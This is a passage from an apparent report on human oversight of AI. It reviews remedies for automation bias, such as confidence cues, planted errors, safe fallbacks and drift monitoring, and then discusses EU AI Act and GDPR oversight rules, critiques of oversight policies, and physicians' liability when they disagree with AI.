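Both kinds of case-by-case information helped, but only by about one extra correct decision in 40 compared with seeing the AI's answer alone. The smaller gain could easily be due to chance. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) also reports only a small improvement from showing an AI's uncertainty compared with showing its prediction.

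Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, use the same study to advise on AI for physicians. They write that showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original figures do not support this. In those cases, showing this accuracy made people more likely to follow the wrong answer than showing the answer alone. It did less harm than showing the confidence figure, but that difference was not statistically significant.

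The remedy is weakest after a distribution shift, because an AI may stay confident as its accuracy falls. Its accuracy on similar past cases is no more reliable as a guide, because those cases predate the shift.

Organisations can also give people written descriptions of an AI's known weaknesses. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, included pictures of two types of woodpecker on which the AI failed. People could tell the birds apart on their own, did worse when they saw the AI's answer, and did well again when they were given a note about the weakness. But someone has to discover a weakness before they can describe it.

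### A traffic light for doubtful advice

If one AI's confidence is unreliable, other AIs may be able to flag its mistakes. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each piece of advice, a coloured light and a rating.

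According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models rate their confidence in the advice, and the light depends on the average of their ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange in between. For example, if the benchmark accuracy is 85% and the ratings are 70%, 80% and 90%, the average is 80% and the light is red.

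Physicians with the light and the benchmark figure scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on each was about 15 points. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points overall, so the new design may recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

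This is the most encouraging result for a single decision, because it comes from a randomised trial with physicians and the design takes little of their time. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, so other models may spot planted errors more easily than errors a model makes by itself. The trial also tested the light and the benchmark figure together, so it does not show which one helped.

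Half the cases in the trial contained an error. If instead only 2% of advice were wrong, and the light turned red for 80% of wrong advice and 10% of correct advice, 1,000 cases would produce 16 justified red lights and 98 false alarms. Doctors might soon stop paying attention to the red lights.

The wording of the accuracy figure may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave people the same percentage either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk protected people better against the AI's biases.

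### Paying people to check

People may accept an AI's answer because checking it is not worth their while. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule. A person who wants to maximise their own payoff accepts the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

P_AI is the AI's chance of being right, P_H is the person's own chance, λ is the cost of their effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one carries no penalty, and the effort of thinking feels like losing 1p. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, so someone who would be right 75% of the time accepts any AI answer with at least a 58% chance of being right.

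A bonus θ for correct independent answers changes the rule to

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ) / (γ + β)

The bias disappears when θ = λ/P_H, or 1.3p in this example.

The researchers tested bonuses on 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, participants could accept the AI's answer or choose their own. One group earned 6p per correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they chose the answer themselves. A third group earned 3p, plus 6p for choosing the answer themselves on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

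| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right, where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose an answer that matched the AI's | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer, but the evidence that they changed accuracy is much weaker. The paper reports the targeted bonus's one-point gain as highly significant, but the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations. By an ordinary test, a difference that small between groups of 60 is well within chance. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so they got about 15 photographs right in five minutes, compared with 16 for people with no bonus.

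Some participants with the flat bonus gamed it by choosing the answer the AI had just given them. Several said they did this for the money, though others who matched the AI may have agreed with it. An employer can pay for correct answers only if it eventually learns what they are, and a bonus tied to low AI confidence does not help people catch errors the AI makes with high confidence.

### Staying alert and in practice

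People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so organisations can plant some to make them more common. At airports, threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. This keeps her looking and lets her employer measure how many threats she catches.

In a 2007 laboratory follow-up to their experiments on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback. The practice helped them keep a better threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

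Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of the benefit. In the earlier example, the radiologist caught only about 10% of the errors when 1% of the reports were wrong. If the hospital adds one planted error for every 40 real reports, about 3.4% of the reports she sees are wrong. The best threshold for flagging a report is then lower, so she catches about 25% of the real errors but also raises about three more false flags per 1,000 reports.

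The hospital can also use the planted errors to measure her performance. With 200 in a year, it could estimate her catch rate to within about six percentage points, but it would learn very little from 20 in a month. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or she will learn to recognise them, and the hospital must remove every one before it can reach a patient's record. The hospital can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so a good score does not show that she would catch the new errors that appear when conditions change.

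*Practice with failures.* Training can also expose people to an AI's mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but still not completely.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of practice cases. Their algorithm finds groups of cases in which people trust an AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group with a phrase such as "highway during the night". Trainees try an example, learn whether they and the AI were right, then read the general rule and look at similar cases. They later repeat the lessons they got wrong.

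When people had the AI's help to judge whether blurred photographs contained a traffic light, those with this training got 82.6% right and those without it got 77.2%. The training had no effect on multiple-choice questions, where the AI was much better than people and gave convincing explanations. Showing the rules on screen during the task, with advice to rely on the AI or ignore it, did not help in either test.

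Training that focuses on failures could also make people too distrustful. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether debugging an AI would improve how people rely on it. Across all groups, participants scored 64% with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. On average, they thought it had been right less than 60% of the time.

*Regular unaided work* is meant to maintain both attention and skill. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave people in a flight simulator ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a long period of automation. These people then noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had no such break. The experiment shows a benefit within one session, but not that unaided work preserves skill over years, which was Bainbridge's reason for recommending it.

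The more the AI helps, the more errors unaided reading adds. In the first hospital's figures, the radiologist was right on 850 of 1,000 images alone and 932 with the AI. If she read every tenth image unaided, the hospital would make about eight more errors per 1,000. It could avoid most of these by running the AI on those images after she records her answer. It would also learn how accurate she is without the AI.

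### Earlier warnings and readier drivers

Staged warnings are meant to help a driver understand the traffic before she takes the wheel. The car might first warn her that she will probably have to take over in 30 seconds, so that she puts down her phone and looks around, and then issue the takeover request.

Early warnings work best when the handover point is known in advance, such as the end of a mapped motorway. Other early warnings depend on a forecast. Suppose a car needs its driver to take over once in 100 hours. Its early warning system catches 90% of these occasions but also gives five false alarms in the same 100 hours. Only about 15% of the warnings are then correct, and the driver may learn to ignore them.

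A car can also watch its driver. A camera can detect that she has looked away or closed her eyes, and the car can then alert her, refuse to start the automation or leave more time for a takeover. If D is the distance at which the car can detect an obstacle and v is its speed, the longest possible time budget is

B = D / v

If a car detects a problem 333 metres ahead, the driver has 10 seconds at 120 km/h and 13.3 seconds at 90 km/h. The car could therefore slow down before anything goes wrong if its driver isn't ready.

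Such monitoring would have addressed one of the failures in the Tempe crash, the operator's long glances away from the road. But it would not have helped the test-track drivers who crashed while looking straight at the object in their path, because a camera that tracks a driver's gaze can't detect whether she understands what she sees.

### Reaching safety without help

If a machine can put itself in a safe state, the person doesn't have to take over by a deadline. For example, if a driver does not answer a takeover request, the car stops, so a slow response delays the journey but does not put her life at risk.

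Suppose a car meets 1,000 situations that it can't handle. It detects 950 of them and requests a takeover, and the driver responds in time to 90% of the requests. A safe stop works in 98% of the remaining cases.

| | No safe stop | With a safe stop |
|---|---|---|
| Car does not detect the problem | 50 | 50 |
| Car detects it, but neither driver nor car responds safely | 95 | 2 |
| Total | 145 | 52 |

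Halving the number of late drivers would prevent about 47 dangerous outcomes if there is no safe stop, but only one if there is. With a safe stop, nearly all the remaining danger comes from silent failures, which never trigger it.

To stop safely, the car therefore has to detect its own failures, and it needs enough working sensors, brakes and power to stop after something has broken, which usually means duplicate parts. It also has to choose a fallback that is safe in the circumstances. Pulling over is usually sensible, but sometimes the car should stay still. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

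Stopping can also cause trouble when many machines do it at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut. Some machines cannot stop. An aircraft, for example, has to keep flying, so its fallback must be a simple and stable way to fly.

The same principle applies outside vehicles. An X-ray AI can withhold its report and put the image in a radiologist's queue, which is safe only if the radiologist reads it before the patient needs the result. A software agent can pause and restore an earlier copy of the files, but it can't take back an email. Designers can help by having the agent leave irreversible steps until last.

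### Detecting a shift across many users

An employer can notice a rise in errors much sooner than a single radiologist, because it sees all the radiologists' cases. Suppose a hospital network has 20 sites and 25 radiologists, who check 5,000 AI reports a week. The AI is wrong on 5% of images. The radiologists correct 60% of its errors and override 1% of its correct reports.

The network can start by counting overrides. An average week has about 198, with a standard deviation of about 14 due to chance. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average, at 239, would go off by chance about once in 14 years. The table shows what happens if the AI's error rate doubles.

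| Per 5,000 reports | Usual week | Errors double, staff keep catching 60% | Errors double, staff catch 10% of the extra ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| Errors corrected | 150 | 300 | 175 |
| Correct reports overridden | 48 | 45 | 45 |
| Total overrides | 198 | 345 | 220 |
| Alarm? | No | Yes | No |

If the radiologists keep catching errors at the same rate, the network gets an alarm within a week. One radiologist applying the same rule to her own 200 reports would get an alarm in fewer than one week in four. But if people tend to miss the new errors, overrides barely rise and the alarm doesn't go off. A steady override rate may therefore mean that the AI is working well or that nobody is noticing its mistakes.

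The network should also count overrides separately for each site, scanner and software version. If only one site gets a new scanner, its extra overrides are hard to see in the network's total. That site handles about 250 reports a week, and four weeks of its own figures would show a doubling of errors about nine times in ten, provided its staff were catching them.

Monitoring the AI's inputs doesn't depend on anyone spotting an error. Ginsberg and colleagues describe an existing method that compares the AI's scores on new cases with its scores on old ones, and that can detect several kinds of artificial change with about 200 cases. It looks for the largest gap between the two sets of scores. For example, if 80% of images usually score below 0.5 and only 60% do this week, the gap is at least 20 percentage points. With n old cases and m new ones, the alarm goes off when

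gap > 1.95 × √(1/n + 1/m)

For 1,000 old cases and 200 new ones, the limit is about 15 points. The factor 1.95 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 0.1% per test, so weekly tests at 20 sites would produce about one false alarm a year. At the more usual risk of 5%, they would produce about one a week.

This method can miss a shift that leaves the scores looking the same, and it can raise an alarm over a harmless one. Ginsberg and colleagues also point out that without correct answers, only changes in the inputs are detectable. Someone has to check actual outcomes to detect a change in the right answer for the same image.

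So the network also needs to know how often the AI is actually wrong. It could pick 4% of images at random each week and have a radiologist read them without seeing the AI's result or a colleague's report. That gives 200 checked cases, enough for a good chance of detecting a doubling of the AI's error rate. These checks would occupy one of the 25 radiologists.

An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. The network could agree on the steps in advance:

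1. On the day of the alarm, stop sending the AI's "normal" reports from the affected site straight to the wards, and find out whether the scanner, the software or the patients have changed.
2. Have radiologists read 200 recent images from that site without the AI.
3. If the AI's error rate has not changed, start using the site's new scores as the basis for comparison.
4. If the AI has become less accurate, compare the radiologists' results with and without it. Hide its verdicts if they do better alone.
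5. Reread the reports issued since the change, beginning with the images that the AI confidently called normal.
6. Run the corrected AI in the background, where nobody acts on its output, until it meets the agreed standard.

Switching the AI off is a safe fallback only if the radiologists can handle the extra work and have kept their skills. The statistical methods behind the alarms are well established, but Ginsberg and colleagues tested detection on stored data. They did not test whether receiving an alarm would help a hospital protect its patients better.

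### Comparing the remedies

An organisation that can adopt only one of these measures should usually begin with random independent checks, because they show whether the others are working. If a system needs a person to respond within seconds, the organisation should begin with a safe fallback instead.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Accepting answers without thinking | Many experiments, mixed results | Takes time and loses some good advice |
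| Explanations | Having no way to check the reasoning | Several experiments: help when the AI is right, harm when it is wrong | Make errors more convincing |
| Confidence or accuracy on similar cases | Not knowing which answers to doubt | Small average gains | Mislead when the AI is overconfident |
| Traffic light from other models | Accepting doubtful advice | One randomised trial with 72 physicians, clear gain | Misses errors that the models share |
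| Bonus for independent answers | Effort that does not pay | One experiment: large effect on behaviour, little on accuracy | Slower work and gaming |
| Planted errors | Fading attention to rare errors | Laboratory experiments and use at airports | Staff time; covers only known errors |
| Practice with failures | A wrong idea of the AI's limits | Gains on some tasks, none on others | Someone must find the weaknesses first |
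| Regular unaided work | Loss of attention and skill | Short-term gain in a simulator; long-term effect unknown | Gives up some of the AI's help |
| Staged warnings | Taking control before understanding | Indirect, mostly from simulators | False alarms |
| Driver monitoring | Looking away | Detects where drivers look, not what they understand | Cameras and alerts |
| Safe fallback | Slow human response | Strong in principle; depends on detecting the failure | Duplicate parts and a safe place to stop |
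| Monitoring by the organisation | Unnoticed decline | Sound statistics, little evidence on outcomes | About 4% of staff time in the example |

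## What do laws assume about the person in the loop?

Laws increasingly require a person to oversee AI, so a hospital may have less choice about that than about whether to plant errors or check random cases. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages, has some of the most detailed rules on what that person must be able to do.

### What Article 14 requires

The Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls access to essential services. The rule on oversight, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The provider, which develops the system, can build in safeguards or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able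 to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the law also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. If each would catch 40% of false matches, and their errors were independent, 36% would get past both, compared with 60% past one. The real benefit is probably smaller, because two similar faces are likely to fool both reviewers. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

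The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The AI Act mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law, but awareness of the bias gives only partial protection. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores despite their training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a warning in the provider's manual does not give a radiologist more time for each case, because the deployer usually decides how many she reads per hour.

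Article 14 also doesn't set the share of errors overseers should catch, or require anyone to measure the share they do catch. The UN rule for self-driving cars is more specific, since it sets a minimum warning time.

### When the rules apply

As of December 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The change came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

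The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* give the same new dates. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. The original Act put medical devices in the product group, so the X-ray AI would probably have until August 2028.

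The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding.

### When a reviewer only signs

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows exceptions, for example when the person has given explicit consent, but that person can then ask for a human to intervene.

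The Dutch data protection authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human intervention. Otherwise, a bank could avoid the rule on such decisions by paying someone to click "confirm". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority, in later guidance, expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. A reviewer who sees only a credit score could hardly consider those other factors.

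Regulators still need a way to tell a real reviewer from a nominal one. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that neither law adequately addresses the quality of oversight.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists common assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers flawed. The paper draws on published research and past failures, and does not interpret the law.

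Organisations may assume that a system will only meet the conditions it was designed for. A self-driving car, for example, may rely on road markings, which can be worn, missing or deliberately altered. The EDPS argues that telling operators about such limits is not enough, and that systems also need safeguards to stop them from working outside them.

Laws also assume that a system will pass unusual cases to a person. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a way for it to hand the case over. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when a claimant's records conflict with the income they declared. This is sensible, but it helps only with problems the system can detect, and would not catch the confident errors that an AI may make after a distribution shift.

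Overseers may also lack the authority, time or means to override a system. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, from 2016 to 2019, officials were supposed to review automated demands for welfare repayments, but many let them through without a proper review because management targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

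Overseers may have enough time and authority and still not use them as the law intends. The EDPS cites an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more inclined to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

These cases show that giving someone the formal power to override is not enough for oversight to work. The EDPS chose them because oversight failed in them, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it fails.

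### Auditing the overseers

The EDPS proposes that outside auditors regularly examine the overseers as well as the system. Auditors would check how much people rely on the output, whether they form a view before seeing it, and whether their workplace allows them to challenge it. One audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Like the approval rates for coding agents, this figure means little unless auditors know how often the officers should have disagreed.

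When a system makes too many decisions for people to check them all, the EDPS suggests reviewing a sample. But reviewers may find an error only after it has done harm, and people whose cases are not in the sample may get no remedy. The sample can also miss errors that mostly affect one small group.

Suppose a welfare algorithm gets 10% of decisions wrong for a group that makes up 3% of claimants, and 2% wrong for everyone else. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would include about 30 people from that group and about three errors affecting them. Nearly one sample in five would include at most one such error, making the problem easy to overlook. If reviewers instead took 300 of the 1,000 decisions from that group, they would find about 30 errors, compared with the six expected at a 2% error rate. They would then have to give those cases less weight when estimating the overall error rate.

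The EDPS also recommends checking a larger share of high-risk and low-confidence decisions. This is a good use of reviewers' time, provided they keep checking some high-confidence decisions too. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) adds that oversight should be more formal and robust where the risk to people is higher.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Audits could make oversight better, but Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks governments rely on it too heavily in the first place. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they can legitimise bad systems. His argument runs roughly as follows:

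1. Policies let public agencies use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. This condition protects the public only if people can do the job.
3. Research suggests that they generally can't, because they follow wrong advice and override good advice.
4. The condition therefore creates a false sense of security, while agencies and vendors can blame the overseer when things go wrong.

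Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 200 of every 1,000 cases. A regulator that assumes reviewers will catch 90% of the errors, and add none, expects 20 errors to remain and may approve the algorithm on that basis. If the reviewers do no better than the radiologist in the earlier example did after the change of scanner, 144 errors remain, and the regulator might have rejected the algorithm if it had known this.

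Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public could then review and approve the plan.

His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. In the fact-checking experiment, for example, people improved on the AI's results when they judged only the statements for which its confidence was low. Whether oversight works depends on the task and the design, which is a good reason to demand evidence for each system.

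Supporters of the AI Act can also reply that it does not rely on oversight alone, since Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. This answers Green's objection in principle, but the EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect people to catch any defects. Green explains how oversight rules could lead agencies to adopt worse systems, but he does not measure how often this happens.

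The strength of his argument also depends on what an agency would do without the rule. Even a weak reviewer may help if the agency would otherwise run the algorithm with no human involved. But if an experienced official would otherwise make the decision, a rule that makes the algorithm seem safe could lead to worse decisions.

Institutional oversight could also fail, since agencies would be writing justifications for projects they already want. Johann Laux's 2023 proposal, which the EDPS describes, starts from the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. It includes limited terms for overseers, shared decisions, published tests of how well oversight works, and a right to challenge the results in court.

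### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had some responsibility, but Uber had designed the system that relied on her attention.

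In medicine, similarly, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators (cited in Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). The researchers explained that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because operators appear to control the technology.

The EDPS recommends that investigators look beyond the operator. If someone misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than a person could handle.

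### The price of disagreeing

Bettelheim also reports evidence that juries may punish doctors for disagreeing with an AI. The study first appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes it. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what jurors heard about an AI. The table shows results for the brain bleed.

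| What jurors heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

When the AI had found the lung cancer, 79% of jurors sided with the patient. Jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they learned how often the AI was wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that many people assume AI gets everything right. The difference between 50% and 56% could be due to chance, so the study is only weak evidence that an AI's agreement protects a doctor when jurors don't know the AI's error rate.

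A trial also gives jurors a misleading sample of a doctor's overrides. Suppose an AI flags 180 images, half of them wrongly. The radiologist rejects 90 of the flags, and is right about 85 of them (94%) but misses a disease in the other five. The 85 patients she spared from unnecessary tests have no reason to sue, so the jury sees one of the five cases she got wrong.

We can express the effect on her decisions as a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a flagged patient has the disease, k the harm of an unnecessary follow-up and M the harm of a missed disease. If L is the extra cost to her of being blamed for rejecting a correct flag, she overrides only when

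p < k / (M + L)

Suppose a missed tumour is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Without the risk of blame, the doctor should override the AI's alarm when the chance of a tumour is below 2%. If the risk of blame makes a missed tumour twice as bad for her, she overrides only when the chance is below 1%. She then orders more scans and corrects fewer of the AI's false alarms. Bernstein raises the same concern about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra tests to protect themselves, but his study measured jurors' verdicts, not how doctors respond to them.

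Legal scholars had worried about the opposite problem, that doctors might reject good advice from an AI if it differed from standard care, because courts usually favour standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this on 2,000 US adults. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

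Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed by either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. Her doctor had either followed or rejected an AI's advice about the dose. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose given | Doctor's response to the AI | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
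|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed it | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected it | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed it | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejected it | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing decisions that led to the same dose separates the effect of disagreeing with the AI from that of departing from standard care. US adults rated a decision 0.42 points lower when it went against the AI, whichever dose the patient received. German physicians rated a non-standard dose 0.76 points lower when the AI had advised against it. The other differences among the German groups were smaller, and two (0.24 and 0.07) could be due to chance.

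Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow an AI that recommends standard care. But even the least popular decision scored above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment used only one invented case, in which the patient always came to harm, and the German physicians worked at academic hospitals and may differ from the experts whom courts appoint.

This pressure can be useful if the AI is more accurate than the doctor, because it may stop her from rejecting good advice. It becomes dangerous if the AI gets worse and the doctor still expects to be blamed for disagreeing. Article 14 would then give her the power to override the AI, but the risk of a lawsuit would discourage her from doing so.

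The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wants to change who pays when clinical AI harms patients. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make a customer cover the vendor's legal costs. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients. Complete protection would remove one reason for doctors to check the AI's work, so dividing liability according to what each party controls seems better.

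The AMA also wants developers to disclose performance data and the limits of their products. Bernstein's results suggest that such data could help a doctor in court, but the figures need to come from recent cases at the doctor's own hospital. If a new scanner has made the AI less accurate, the developer's original error rate could make a doctor who sensibly overrode the AI look reckless.
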